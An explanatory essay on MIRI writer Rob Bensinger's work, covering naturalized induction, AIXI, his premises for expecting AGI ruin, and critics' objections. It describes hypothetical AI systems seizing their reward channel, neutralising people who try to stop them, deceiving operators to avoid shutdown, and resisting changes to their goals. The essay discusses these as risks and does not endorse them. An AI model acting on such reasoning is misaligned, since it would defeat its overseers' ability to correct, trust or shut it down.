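# Rob Bensinger on MIRI's case for AI risk and its strategic pessimism

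## Bensinger's work at MIRI and the philosophy behind it

Rob Bensinger is a writer and editor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger advanced AI poses to humanity. He has worked there since about 2013, in research support, editing and communications. He has written some of the clearest explanations of why MIRI's staff expect AI development to end in catastrophe.

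MIRI fears that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. AGI is AI that can reason across the full range of subjects that humans can. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in every kind of intellectual work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including when the system is very capable.

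Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up AI development. He came to think that future systems might become superintelligent and dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that risk, which most scientists in the field then ignored. It took its present name in 2013. *MIRI's Approach* describes the institute's mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact". Its staff concentrated on software written from scratch rather than emulations of human brains, and much of their work was mathematics about idealised agents. An ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, by one employee's account. In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, a change it announced in January 2024. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president,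 Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

Bensinger's work at MIRI has been largely editorial. He edited *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), a collection of Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, and worked on later MIRI books, the blog and the newsletter. He and Alana Horowitz Friedman signed the newsletter's June 2026 issue, in which MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary channel. StopWatch covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction because MIRI hopes this will lead people who do not yet worry about extinction to consider its views on the subject.

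Much of what Bensinger publishes draws partly on other people's thinking, and he usually acknowledges this. On his profile at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he says his posts give his own views unless he indicates otherwise, though he and his employer "agree about an awful lot". He wrote one essay from Soares's notes and another to publicize a point Yudkowsky had made. He also took part in and published the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, in which Yudkowsky debated researchers from outside MIRI such as Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

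His philosophical posts of 2013 and 2014 came about in a similar way. Yudkowsky wrote down his thoughts on an open problem on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger then worked out an order of explanation and drafted the posts, and Yudkowsky and others commented on the drafts. This was meant to get open problems written up without taking much of Yudkowsky's time. Bensinger therefore contributed the exposition and some of the arguments to a problem that came from Yudkowsky.

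### Naturalized induction

Induction means predicting future data from past data. Bensinger (2020) gathers the posts in *Naturalized Induction* and defines their shared problem as finding a method of induction that lets the reasoner treat itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it is reasoning about.

The first post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, introduces an imaginary agent named Cai, which receives a sequence of colours (cyan, magenta, yellow) and must predict the next ones. Cai assumes that its world is a grid of white, black and grey tiles that change by fixed local laws, and that each patch of colour it registers comes from a neighbouring tile. A theory about tiles doesn't predict colours by itself, so Cai also needs a rule connecting the two, for example that black tiles produce cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta. Bensinger calls such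 a rule a bridge hypothesis when the agent assigns it a probability and can revise it. Bridge hypotheses can also link an agent's internal states to its own hardware.

Bensinger then gives two theories that fit Cai's past data equally well. One has a simple bridge and complicated laws for the tiles. The other adds an exception to the bridge, so that a grey tile to the north shows up as cyan. This reduces the laws to a single rule, that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades. The theories predict different colours next, so an agent needs some way to weigh complexity in the bridge against complexity in the physics. If bridges may be arbitrarily complicated, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some experience. If they must be very simple, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations.

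The usual formal picture of an agent does not allow for beliefs of this kind. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, illustrates that picture with two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. "Alice" is the agent and "Everett" is everything else. Each machine's output appears on the other's input tape. Suppose Alice starts with four equally likely hypotheses: Everett always outputs 0, always outputs 1, copies its input, or reverses its input. Alice outputs 1 and receives 1. This rules out the first and last hypotheses and raises the other two to 50 per cent each. If Alice's goal is to receive 1s, it will now output 1 forever.

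This works well as long as the agent and the world interact only by exchanging bits on a tape. But a real machine can fall into a volcano, which would destroy it whatever its sensors report. Alice has no hypothesis in which Everett scrambles its memory or crushes it. Bensinger calls agents built on this model Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct but interact.

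### AIXI and the anvil

The most admired Cartesian design rests on the work of Ray Solomonoff. Take every program that a universal Turing machine can run, and give each program *p* a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), where ℓ(*p*) is its length in bits. Each further bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string of data *x* is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over every *p* whose output begins with *x*.

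As data arrive, the inductor discards the programs that predicted wrongly and rescales the weights of the rest. No computer can carry out this calculation, but if the best rule for some data is 1,000 bits long, the inductor is guaranteed to need at most 1,000 bits of evidence to rank that rule first.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, turned this predictor into an agent called AIXI. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, and keeps the programs that would have produced its whole history given the actions it took. It then plans ahead to some horizon, assuming the best available action at each of its own turns and averaging over the programs by weight at each of the environment's turns. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. The programs receive AIXI's actions as input, so they don't have to predict them. None of the programs can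 fully describe AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*. AIXItl is itself longer than *l*, so it is also missing from its own hypotheses.

In one thought experiment, a robot runs AIXI on an impossible computer, is rewarded for scientific exploration and has an anvil within reach. If the anvil lands on the computer, AIXI will receive no more data. Two programs that might predict the outcome both reproduce everything AIXI has observed so far, but the first goes on producing images after the impact and the second halts. The halting program needs an additional instruction. If that instruction adds ten bits, the program starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, and since both fit the past equally well, no evidence changes those odds before the anvil falls. Bensinger compares AIXI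 to someone whose toaster has burned them in implausible ways all morning. That person has reason to expect another burn, but hardly any to expect that the universe will cease to exist if they try again.

He describes two other problems that arise from the same fault. AIXI aims to maximize its reward signal, so once it has learned enough about its own circuitry, its best plan is to seize the reward channel, whatever its programmers meant to encourage. It also cannot predict how a hardware upgrade would affect its reasoning, because it does not model how its reasoning depends on its hardware.

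A bridge hypothesis lets Cai predict how an anvil would affect its experience. Suppose Cai's goal is to turn as many tiles grey as possible, and it has learned that its colour data depend on one tile in its own body, the sensor. It can then predict that if an anvil crushes that tile, the colours will stop. It can also predict that without a sensor its actions will no longer fit the world, and fewer tiles will turn grey. Cai therefore has a reason to avoid anvils without being programmed to fear them. The same reasoning covers the hardware that stores Cai's goal, so Cai will also avoid changes that would give it a different one. This illustrates a claim that is very important to the case for AI risk, that agents with very different goals all have reason to protect themselves. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already made the general claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which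 Bensinger lists among the references to his posts. Bensinger did not offer an algorithm, and said that even stating how bridge hypotheses should work in principle was an open problem.

AIXI's supporters had answers, and Bensinger presented those he could think of in a mock conversation, *The Problem with AIXI*. A fictional defender called Xia proposes repairs, and "Rob B" rejects them.

- Xia would let AIXI scan its own transistors. Rob B replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings and still have no hypothesis on which its future choices depend on those transistors.
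- Xia would train AIXI with small punishments as it nears a cliff. Rob B objects that AIXI may notice the trainer's hand moving to the button, infer that the punishments will stop when the trainer leaves, and test the idea.
- Xia points out that somewhere in AIXI's pool there must be a program that reasons like a physicalist, and that AIXI could follow its lead. In Rob B's view AIXI would first need enough sense to know when to defer to it.

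Three anonymous AIXI specialists also commented on the drafts, and one corrected Bensinger's claim that the standard hypothesis space leaves out data sequences that end. AIXI, the specialist replied, necessarily includes programs that halt or loop forever without further output, and these amount to a belief in death. The specialist put the prior probability of dying at time *t* at about 2^(−K(*t*)), where K(*t*) is the length of the shortest description of *t*, and suspected that the right experience could push it close to 1. So the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction is too strong. The complexity argument still supports the weaker claim that AIXI seems unlikely to take that possibility seriously in time.

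The other main reply compares AIXI with humans. A learner that has never encountered an anvil does not know that anvils are dangerous, however it models itself. One commenter under the dialogue said that only constant supervision had kept his children from maiming themselves. Another had discussed the problem with Hutter, who expected AIXI to build a good enough model of its body by watching its actions through a camera. People believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and still mostly avoided falling objects. But they also had pain, which is the kind of hand-built patch Xia recommends. Such patches work for dangers that evolution or a programmer has met before, so Bensinger's argument is strongest for dangers that nobody foresaw.

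Hutter has since accepted the basic description. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside. They tested the most direct repair, letting Solomonoff's prior predict the agent's actions and observations together as one sequence. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the repaired agent fails to learn even an environment that just returns its last action. In the proof, an imagined adversary chooses these sequences, and an agent choosing its own actions might never produce them. After a standard rescaling of the prior, the agent does learn deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version that MIRI researchers built in 2015 with "reflective oracles", which put the agent and the environments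 it considers on the same level of computability, though this version still assumes unlimited computing power. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a more radical theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021, and Kosoy explained its use for naturalized induction on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger warns that, given enough time, AIXI would work out that its best policy is to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might try to stop it. But he doubted that Cartesian designs would get so far. In the comments under *Bridge Collapse*, he predicted that a Cartesian AI meant to improve itself "would probably just break". He worried more that the people best suited to designing transparent systems would spend their time on a dead end while a project built on "sloppy, quick-and-dirty search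 processes" got to AGI first. That was a good guess about where progress would come from, since today's leading systems came out of large-scale training and owe little to AIXI. But his view that any sufficiently smart AI must have explicit hypotheses about how physical processes carry out its own computations has held up less well. Standard language model training includes nothing designed to produce such hypotheses, and engineers have made the models very capable without solving naturalized induction. Perhaps the models absorb a workable picture of themselves from human writing.

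### Consciousness and danger

The sequence often refers to experience, but Bensinger meant something narrower than a theory of consciousness. He notes that words like "belief" and "perception" are shorthand when he applies them to Cai, and that he does not assume every artificial scientist is conscious. In a footnote to *The Problem with AIXI*, he discusses qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, and says that AIXI's framework contains nothing like human consciousness. He does see a similarity, because AIXI treats its sensory bits as basic and irreducible, much as people are inclined to treat their sensations.

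Bensinger is a physicalist about human minds. He told a commenter that dualists are wrong to think the mental parts of the universe can't be redescribed in physical terms, though he expects the redescription to be very long. This view allows for conscious machines, but it doesn't imply that consciousness is a by-product of intelligence.

MIRI states its own position more explicitly in *Powerful planners, not sentient software* (2015), which responds to a story then common in the press, that AI might spontaneously become sentient and turn on its makers. MIRI agrees with the AI scientist Andrew Ng that this is unrealistic, and argues that the danger comes from planning. A powerful planner needs a model of the world and a procedure that searches for actions leading to a specified kind of future. If such a system's goal is to cure cancer, its model may include the facts that the quickest route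 involves kidnapping people for experiments, that its operators would shut it down if they knew, and that a shutdown would delay the cure. Those facts and the goal lead to a plan to deceive the operators until the system can resist them, without hatred or any other feeling.

MIRI also quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, on why the side effects may be severe. A system that optimises a function of only some of the variables in its world will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables. Restricting the system to proposing plans does not obviously help, because a search for plans that win human approval can turn up one that merely looks good.

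MIRI concedes in a footnote that programmers could probably make a conscious AI, and that it would then be a moral patient, a being whose preferences count for their own sake. A footnote in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* likewise extends "aligned with human interests" to the interests of all sentient beings, including sentient machines if anyone builds them.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* argued that if machines can be conscious, a future in which they gradually replace people might not be a catastrophe, and complained that people worried about AI risk treat the matter as irrelevant. A reply on MIRI's behalf said that its staff had thought about consciousness "quite a bit" and did not want it ignored. Consciousness can be set aside when asking whether an AI would deceive its operators, since that depends on its goals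 and planning. But the commenter has a point about the outcome. Bensinger predicts that AGI will kill humanity and create little of value in its place, and it is hard to judge the second part without some view about which minds would exist afterwards and whether they would feel anything.

### Rules for disagreement

Bensinger has also written about how people should argue. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) is his version of a list by Duncan Sabien, another writer in the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. Bensinger presents his version tentatively, partly to find out where others disagree. Under the first norm, truth-seeking, people should help build a social setting that rewards accurate beliefs, and avoid winning by "symmetric weapons", tools that work about as well for someone who is wrong as for someone who is right. Mockery would be an example, since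 it can work without evidence.

*Rationalist Discourse Is Like Physicist Motors*, a post written in reply, argues against the whole category of rationalist discourse. Physics explains why one motor wastes energy and another does not, but nobody speaks of "physicist motors" as a distinct kind. Similarly, the laws of probability and decision theory govern any conversation that accomplishes anything, so a special code for rationalists looks suspect. This is a stronger objection to the label than to the first norm, which one can defend on the same grounds because a symmetric weapon moves people's beliefs without regard to the evidence.

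He has also recommended the Ideological Turing Test (ITT), which tests whether you can state an opponent's view so that its holders recognise it as theirs. He thinks steelmanning, or constructing the strongest version of an opposing view, has a narrower use, because no opponent may hold the improved version. He favours civility but distinguishes it from "charity" in interpretation, which can lead a reader to credit people with more sensible views than they have.

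The AIXI dialogue shows how hard it is to pass the Ideological Turing Test alone. Bensinger invented the character Xia, and he asked real AIXI researchers for their reactions, which he posted under *The Problem with AIXI*. One researcher found the dialogue far more thoughtful than the average criticism of AIXI, but thought that verbal arguments seldom prove anything conclusively and wanted more of the effort to go into formal work.

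## The argument that AGI will probably kill everyone

Bensinger set out his case in two posts. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published in April, lists ten reasons and began as a Twitter thread. He wrote it because Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work, wanted an alternative to Yudkowsky's long and technical *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The philosopher David Chalmers had also asked for a standard version of the argument with premises and a conclusion, and Bensinger supplied one in May in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He published it without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it.

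Some people might already have called GPT-4 an AGI, so Bensinger set a higher threshold, "STEM-level AGI", which he defined as AI with the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning in all the hard sciences. He admitted that this was vague. When commenters pressed him, he said he meant an AI at least as productive as a human scientist who makes original contributions to a hard science, including in designing experiments and operating equipment.

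His argument has five premises:

1. A STEM-level AGI that understands its situation, and does not value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill everyone if it can.
2. STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will quickly scale these systems up until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment and global coordination are very unlikely to come before STEM-level AGI, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill everyone.
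5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

He calls each of the first three a "strong default", meaning that it holds unless a breakthrough changes the situation.

### Why most goals would be dangerous

Premise 1 depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and removing threats. Bensinger needs a stronger version, in which a wide range of goals would give an AGI reason to kill all humans when the opportunity arises. He argues for it in three steps. First, STEM-level AGIs will behave as though they have goals. Second, most goals would give an AGI reason to kill us if it had an easy and reliable way to do it. Humans could threaten almost any goal, and our bodies and food supply contain matter and energy that an AGI could use for something else. Third, even careful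 developers will struggle to remove this incentive from an AGI strong enough for a pivotal act, a single large action that stops others from destroying the world with AGI.

Bensinger uses "goal" to mean only that a system's outputs steer the world towards some outcomes over others. The system doesn't need to be conscious, have a single stable aim or act through anything except text. One commenter suggested that an agent seeking novelty would not be steering towards any particular state of the world. Bensinger replied that an agent arranging to have more new experiences in future does have a goal in his sense, while one that always picks the action least like its previous ones, whatever the consequences, does not. He expects AGIs to have goals because original science requires a mind to pick out the few questions that matter from an enormous number that don't, and it will be hard to keep a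 mind that is strategic about its own thoughts from being strategic about the world.

Another commenter thought an AGI would by default be indifferent to humans. An AGI that depends on human industry for its electricity and chips would harm itself by killing the workers. Bensinger's wording allows for this, since the AGI strikes only when it can do so easily and reliably, but premise 3 then has to be stronger, because the AGI must be able to replace the human economy as well as defeat humans.

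To support the third step, Bensinger cites MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. He also expects that limiting how hard an AI tries, or halting its thoughts when they approach dangerous subjects, would either fail or cripple the AI. MIRI's failure is evidence that the problem is hard to solve on paper, but it is weaker evidence about trained networks, because MIRI was mostly studying idealised agents.

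### The randomly sampled plan

The April post makes the same point without mentioning goals. Bensinger asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that could be written in some formal language. They know only that the plan would succeed at something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain running on a computer. In MIRI's copy of the post, he says that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone. The task is so hard that success usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Plans are also more likely to succeed if they include steps to gather resources and eliminate threats.

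MIRI's 2015 essay on powerful planners said the danger lay in a system's search for plans. Bensinger says it lies in the plans themselves, and that people are mistaken to blame "something murky about 'agents'" or self-awareness. Richard Ngo objected that agents trying to achieve goals were exactly what worried him. Bensinger gave a practical reason for focusing on plans in the comments under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He argued that people who picture a dangerous program as a lion will think a cage is enough, but a dangerous sequence of actions stays dangerous even when humans carry it out.

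It is less clear that lethal plans would dominate the draw. Suppose that longer plans get less weight, as they do in Solomonoff's prior, and, for illustration, that instructions to seize resources and remove threats add 20 bits to a plan. Adding those instructions then reduces a plan's weight to about a millionth of what it was. Even if the longer plans always work, they will dominate only if fewer than about one in a million of the shorter plans work. Bensinger may believe that, but he doesn't show that it's true. A commenter similarly objected that a plan for taking over the world might be more complicated than a harmless plan for the same task.

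Another commenter agreed that the sampled plan would be dangerous, but for a different reason. The shortest successful plan would probably be to run some short program and obey it, and the program would turn out to be an alien superintelligence. So this commenter thought the argument was nearly circular. Bensinger answered that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. That is a fair reply to the charge of circularity, but it leaves open what we can learn from such plans about the AI that companies are building.

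### From plans to trained networks

Bensinger's third reason in the April post is that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, called Bensinger's intuition about training "wildly wrong". Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Pope argued that this process does not pick at random from all the networks that would do well. Others added that it strongly favours simple solutions.

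Bensinger's defenders pointed out that weighting plans by length already favours simplicity, and one cited evidence that gradient descent behaves much like drawing random networks until one performs well. Pope replied that any training process can be described as random sampling with some bias, so the argument depends on which bias, and that Bensinger had given no reason to think a bias over written plans describes gradient descent better than it describes human learning. One defender thought it was enough that the biases differ from ours. Pope answered that people's biases also differ from each other's without making them all lethal to one another, and that training on human writing pushes networks towards human habits of thought.

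Bensinger copied Pope's first objection into the comments and noted that he had not replied to it. But he had conceded in a footnote to the post that neither picture is "a particularly good approximation" of machine learning. He said his point was that we trust plans in ordinary life because they are weak or because human brains produced them, and AI systems lack human psychology and won't stay weak. He doesn't think imitation solves this, since a system can model humans without being like one, just as a weather model can model clouds without being like a cloud. This version of the argument is more modest and easier to defend. It removes a reason for trusting an AI's plans, but it doesn't establish that nearly all of those plans would be lethal.

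### Why value loading is hard

Value loading means making an AI hold particular values, not just understand them. Bensinger considers understanding much easier to achieve because it is useful for almost any goal. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would want to know what people wanted. Critics have since disputed how far language models' good grasp of human values weakens the premise.

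He divides the premise into four claims:

- AGIs won't share human values if nobody tries to align them.
- Giving one of the first AGIs all our core values is close to impossible.
- Giving it just enough of them to prevent a catastrophe is also very hard.
- So is getting it to want to carry out a pivotal act safely.

For the first claim, he argues that intelligence does not determine goals. Accepting valid logic helps with nearly every project, so capable minds will tend to do it, but caring about humans helps with far fewer. Human kindness also came from an unusual history that AI developers are not reproducing. Soares suggests that it developed because our ancestors relied on people outside their families, could not calculate the genetic payoff of each favour, and lived too recently for natural selection to have narrowed their concern again.

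The complexity of human values is a good reason to believe the second claim, but the argument mainly needs the third, since an AI could miss most of what people care about and still not want to kill them. To support the third claim, Bensinger relies on problems with training. Developers can reward behaviour that resembles what they want, but they can't directly write in the motive, and they can't train the system on real examples of an AGI killing people. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which training can correct, whereas a bad goal may produce good behaviour in every test. The goal then has to produce good behaviour the first time the system is powerful enough to do real damage, and nobody knows how to inspect an AI that is designing nanotechnology and confirm that it is thinking only about the room it is supposed to be working on.

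These problems explain how training could go wrong, but not how often it would. Bensinger also mentions that an AGI could be safe without valuing human survival. He would consider safety more likely if the system did not represent humans internally and other precautions were also taken.

### Capability and time

For premise 3, Bensinger argues that some early developers will be able to build AGIs that could take over the world, that many others will soon be able to do the same, and that some of them will be careless. He counts STEM-level AGI as "invented" once a developer correctly recognises that it could build one within a year. He thinks humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of that point, and plausibly within three months or a year.

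This timetable depends on AI passing human ability quickly. Bensinger notes that evolution never selected our ancestors for science, and that people can barely multiply two long numbers in their heads. Engineers can train AI directly for scientific ability and add more hardware. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains an AGI could probably run many copies. He cites AlphaGo and its successors, which went within a year from losing to the weakest professional Go players to being unbeatable. In his view, any one of these advantages could be enough to take an AGI quickly past human ability, and it would have to lack all of them to stay near human level for long.

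A commenter replied that most of this shows only that the upper limit is high. The commenter noted that buildings could also be far taller than they are, but nobody expects their height to jump suddenly. Another common argument for sudden gains is based on human evolution, which slowly produced brains that then learned much faster than evolution could improve them. Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this happened for reasons specific to evolution.

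A commenter, Ryan, expected AI to progress quickly but steadily through the human range over a few years, and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent. Bensinger answered that he would call four years "very soon", and that his real claim was that humanity won't have decades. Two and a half years of working with STEM-level AGI before any system could destroy the world would hardly change his estimate, but six years would noticeably raise his hopes. The case therefore doesn't depend on AGI becoming superhuman overnight, although the April post says this could happen "immediately (or very quickly)".

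Bensinger quotes Soares to explain how intelligence would become physical power. Soares expects that a sufficiently capable mind could design molecular machines and hire people over the internet to make the parts. Commenters objected that new technology takes repeated experiments, and that no amount of intelligence shortens an hour in a centrifuge. Ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, show that molecular machines can exist, but not that an AI could design useful new ones with little laboratory work.

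As further evidence that the technology would spread, Bensinger points out that other groups matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT in less than ten years. He doesn't expect rival AGIs to protect us, because if none of them values human survival, none has a reason to stop another from killing everyone.

In April 2023 Bensinger thought STEM-level AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away, and was probably not 50 or 150. He declined to argue for these estimates at length, partly because a public debate about how to build AGI could speed up the work. If AGI were 50 years away, he would still consider it the largest single risk humanity faces. But if he learned that it was 200 years away, he would be "outright optimistic", evidently because he thinks people could solve alignment if they had enough time.

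### How strong defaults add up

Bensinger calls premise 4 fairly obvious, but several strong defaults can combine into something much weaker. The following figures are illustrative and are not his. Suppose ruin requires four things: no breakthrough comes in time, AGI does not value human survival, it therefore wants to kill everyone, and it is able to. Give each a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold:

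0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If each step has a probability of 95 per cent, the combined probability is about 81 per cent. For the combined probability to reach 90 per cent, each step needs about 97.4 per cent. A two-thirds chance of extinction would be appalling, but most people would not call it "very likely".

Bensinger anticipates this objection and gives two replies. The first is to stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. Premise 4 then holds by definition, and the question becomes whether the first three premises are that strong. The second is to switch to a probabilistic argument. The product above covers only one path to disaster, and if one of the steps fails, AI might still cause a catastrophe in some other way.

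Bensinger says the real reason people expect ruin is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and that he arranged the premises so critics could say which one they reject. Updating this way is a reasonable way to form a belief about the future, but it makes the belief harder to check, because he doesn't say how much each line of evidence changes his view, and some overlap. For instance, the difficulty of alignment supports premises 1, 2 and 5.

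In premise 5, Bensinger calls the absence of breakthroughs "very likely", but in explaining it he only "weakly" predicts that there won't be any. He notes that the premise is stronger than he needs, since a breakthrough might not be enough. The argument would be sounder if he claimed only that a sufficient breakthrough is unlikely. In support of that, he points out, among other things, that secure and reliable versions of complex software usually lag far behind ordinary ones, and that few people were taking the danger seriously in 2023.

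### What he assumes about society

Moskovitz thought MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, since it seemed to assume that people would react too late and governments would fail. Stefan Schubert, a researcher who has written on effective altruism, noticed that nine of the ten reasons in the April post concerned AI and only one concerned society's response. He thought the list was therefore a better case for taking the risk seriously than for predicting ruin.

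Bensinger answered both in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). Deployment here means using AGI, or keeping it contained, before someone else destroys the world with it. He says his pessimism depends on strong claims about AI but only weak ones about people. One of the weak claims is that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so (again an invented figure), there would be about a 92 per cent chance that at least one did. Another weak claim is that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts to match the importance and difficulty of a problem.

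Bensinger doesn't claim to know whether people will panic and ban some kinds of AI. A panic might delay superintelligence by 5 years, or even 20, but he would still expect catastrophe if it came in 2055 instead of 2035. Schubert saw a tension between uncertainty about society and confidence in doom. Bensinger agreed, and said this uncertainty was one of the largest reasons he had any hope. But he thinks the required response is so large and unusual that he can bet against it without predicting the details. This reasoning holds if alignment is as hard as he believes. Someone who thinks alignment is only moderately hard has to give politics more weight, because ordinary regulation and caution might be enough.

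### Many paths to disaster

Bensinger considers disaster disjunctive, meaning that many different paths lead to it, while survival requires several things to go right together. People often assume instead that extinction requires a long chain of events, so that breaking any link would save us. Bensinger's view comes from *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022), a post he helped edit. In it, Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent. Soares acknowledged that the requirements for survival are correlated, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied. A civilization competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others.

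Bensinger himself offers NASA launches as a counterexample, since they also need many things to go right at once and most succeed. A rocket with 1,000 essential parts, each 99.999 per cent reliable and failing independently, would work about 99 per cent of the time. We can therefore infer little from the number of requirements for survival until we know how likely humanity is to meet each one. Bensinger concludes only that the disjunctive view allows high confidence in ruin when enough evidence supports it.

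Aryeh Englander, who studies AI risk, questioned that confidence in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Bensinger reproduces in a footnote. Englander understood why uncertainty within Yudkowsky's picture of the world might not reduce the danger. But he argued that the picture itself could be wrong, and that thoughtful people such as Christiano, Shah and the economist Robin Hanson held views that implied much lower risk. If someone gives Yudkowsky's view an 80 per cent chance of being right, and thinks it implies a 95 per cent risk while the alternatives imply 10 per cent, their combined estimate is 78 per cent. These numbers are also only an illustration, but doubt about a theory can lower a very high estimate in this way.

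Yudkowsky answered that nobody can "milk" uncertainty for a good outcome. Not understanding rockets doesn't improve your odds of landing on the Moon, and if you see basic obstacles to building a flying machine, recruiting more optimists with different theories won't make it fly. He said every doomed world would contain people insisting that all was well, so someone who always deferred to them could never notice real danger.

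This is a good reason not to go by the number of optimists or start from even odds. It doesn't fully answer Englander, who had already said that the alternative views need weighting and that random optimists should not count for much. The existence of optimists may be weak evidence, since there would be some in any case, but their arguments could still be right. To keep his estimate very high, Yudkowsky has to show that those arguments deserve very little weight, and the comparison with rockets assumes much of what Englander was asking him to prove.

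## What critics and recent AI systems say about the argument

### How far researchers disagreed

Soares's estimate of more than 90 per cent was unusual even among people who worked on AI risk. In May 2021 Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). The recipients came from MIRI, OpenAI (including some who had recently left), DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

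He asked two questions about the chance that the future would have "drastically less" value than it could have had. The first gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". For the first question, he asked people to compare our future with one in which humanity made an enormous effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers, running as brain emulations, work on safety for 200 subjective years before AGI arrives.

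The median answer was 20 per cent to the question about research and 30 per cent to the question about intentions. The means were about 30 and 40 per cent. One respondent answered 1.9 and 2 per cent, and another answered 98 and 96 per cent.

These figures cover more than extinction. One respondent, who gave 20 per cent to both questions, pointed out that the wording also includes a wonderful future that could have been much better. The sample was also far from neutral, since everyone surveyed already worked on AI risk and only 38 per cent replied. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that knowing his views may have influenced their answers. Paul Christiano and others commented on the wording beforehand, but Bensinger didn't take all their suggestions.

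In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10 per cent to a claim much like his survey question about research. To his surprise, only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations in the survey (58 per cent) gave an answer above 10 per cent. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but accepted that the result cast some doubt on his original prediction.

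In 2023 Bensinger tried another way of getting people to state their disagreements, because he was tired of Twitter arguments about who was a "doomer" and who was an "accelerationist". He made a table called "AI Views Snapshots", which lists a dozen statements. People mark how likely they think each one is and which answers a reasonable, informed person could give. Most of the statements concern "STEM+ AI", which he defined as AI better at STEM research than the best human scientists, a higher threshold than STEM-level AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used much the same definition for a survey of AI experts.

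The table has questions about whether STEM+ AI will exist by 2035 or 2100, whether it will disempower humanity within ten years or three months, and whether researchers will solve enough of alignment in time. Other questions are whether governments will be reasonable and whether never building STEM+ AI would be a huge tragedy. Bensinger filled in a copy as an example, but put it behind a link so that it wouldn't influence other people's answers. One reader was worried that someone from a technical alignment organisation gave a probability of about 90 per cent that technical research is less useful than policy work. MIRI announced a move towards policy soon afterwards.

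Some answers were very far from MIRI's. One commenter gave a probability of more than 99 per cent that researchers would solve enough of alignment, and less than 1 per cent that AI would disempower humanity within ten years of STEM+ AI. Another noticed that the three-month statement combines two claims, that AI will advance very fast and that it will be misaligned, so someone who rejects the statement may disagree with Bensinger about only one of them.

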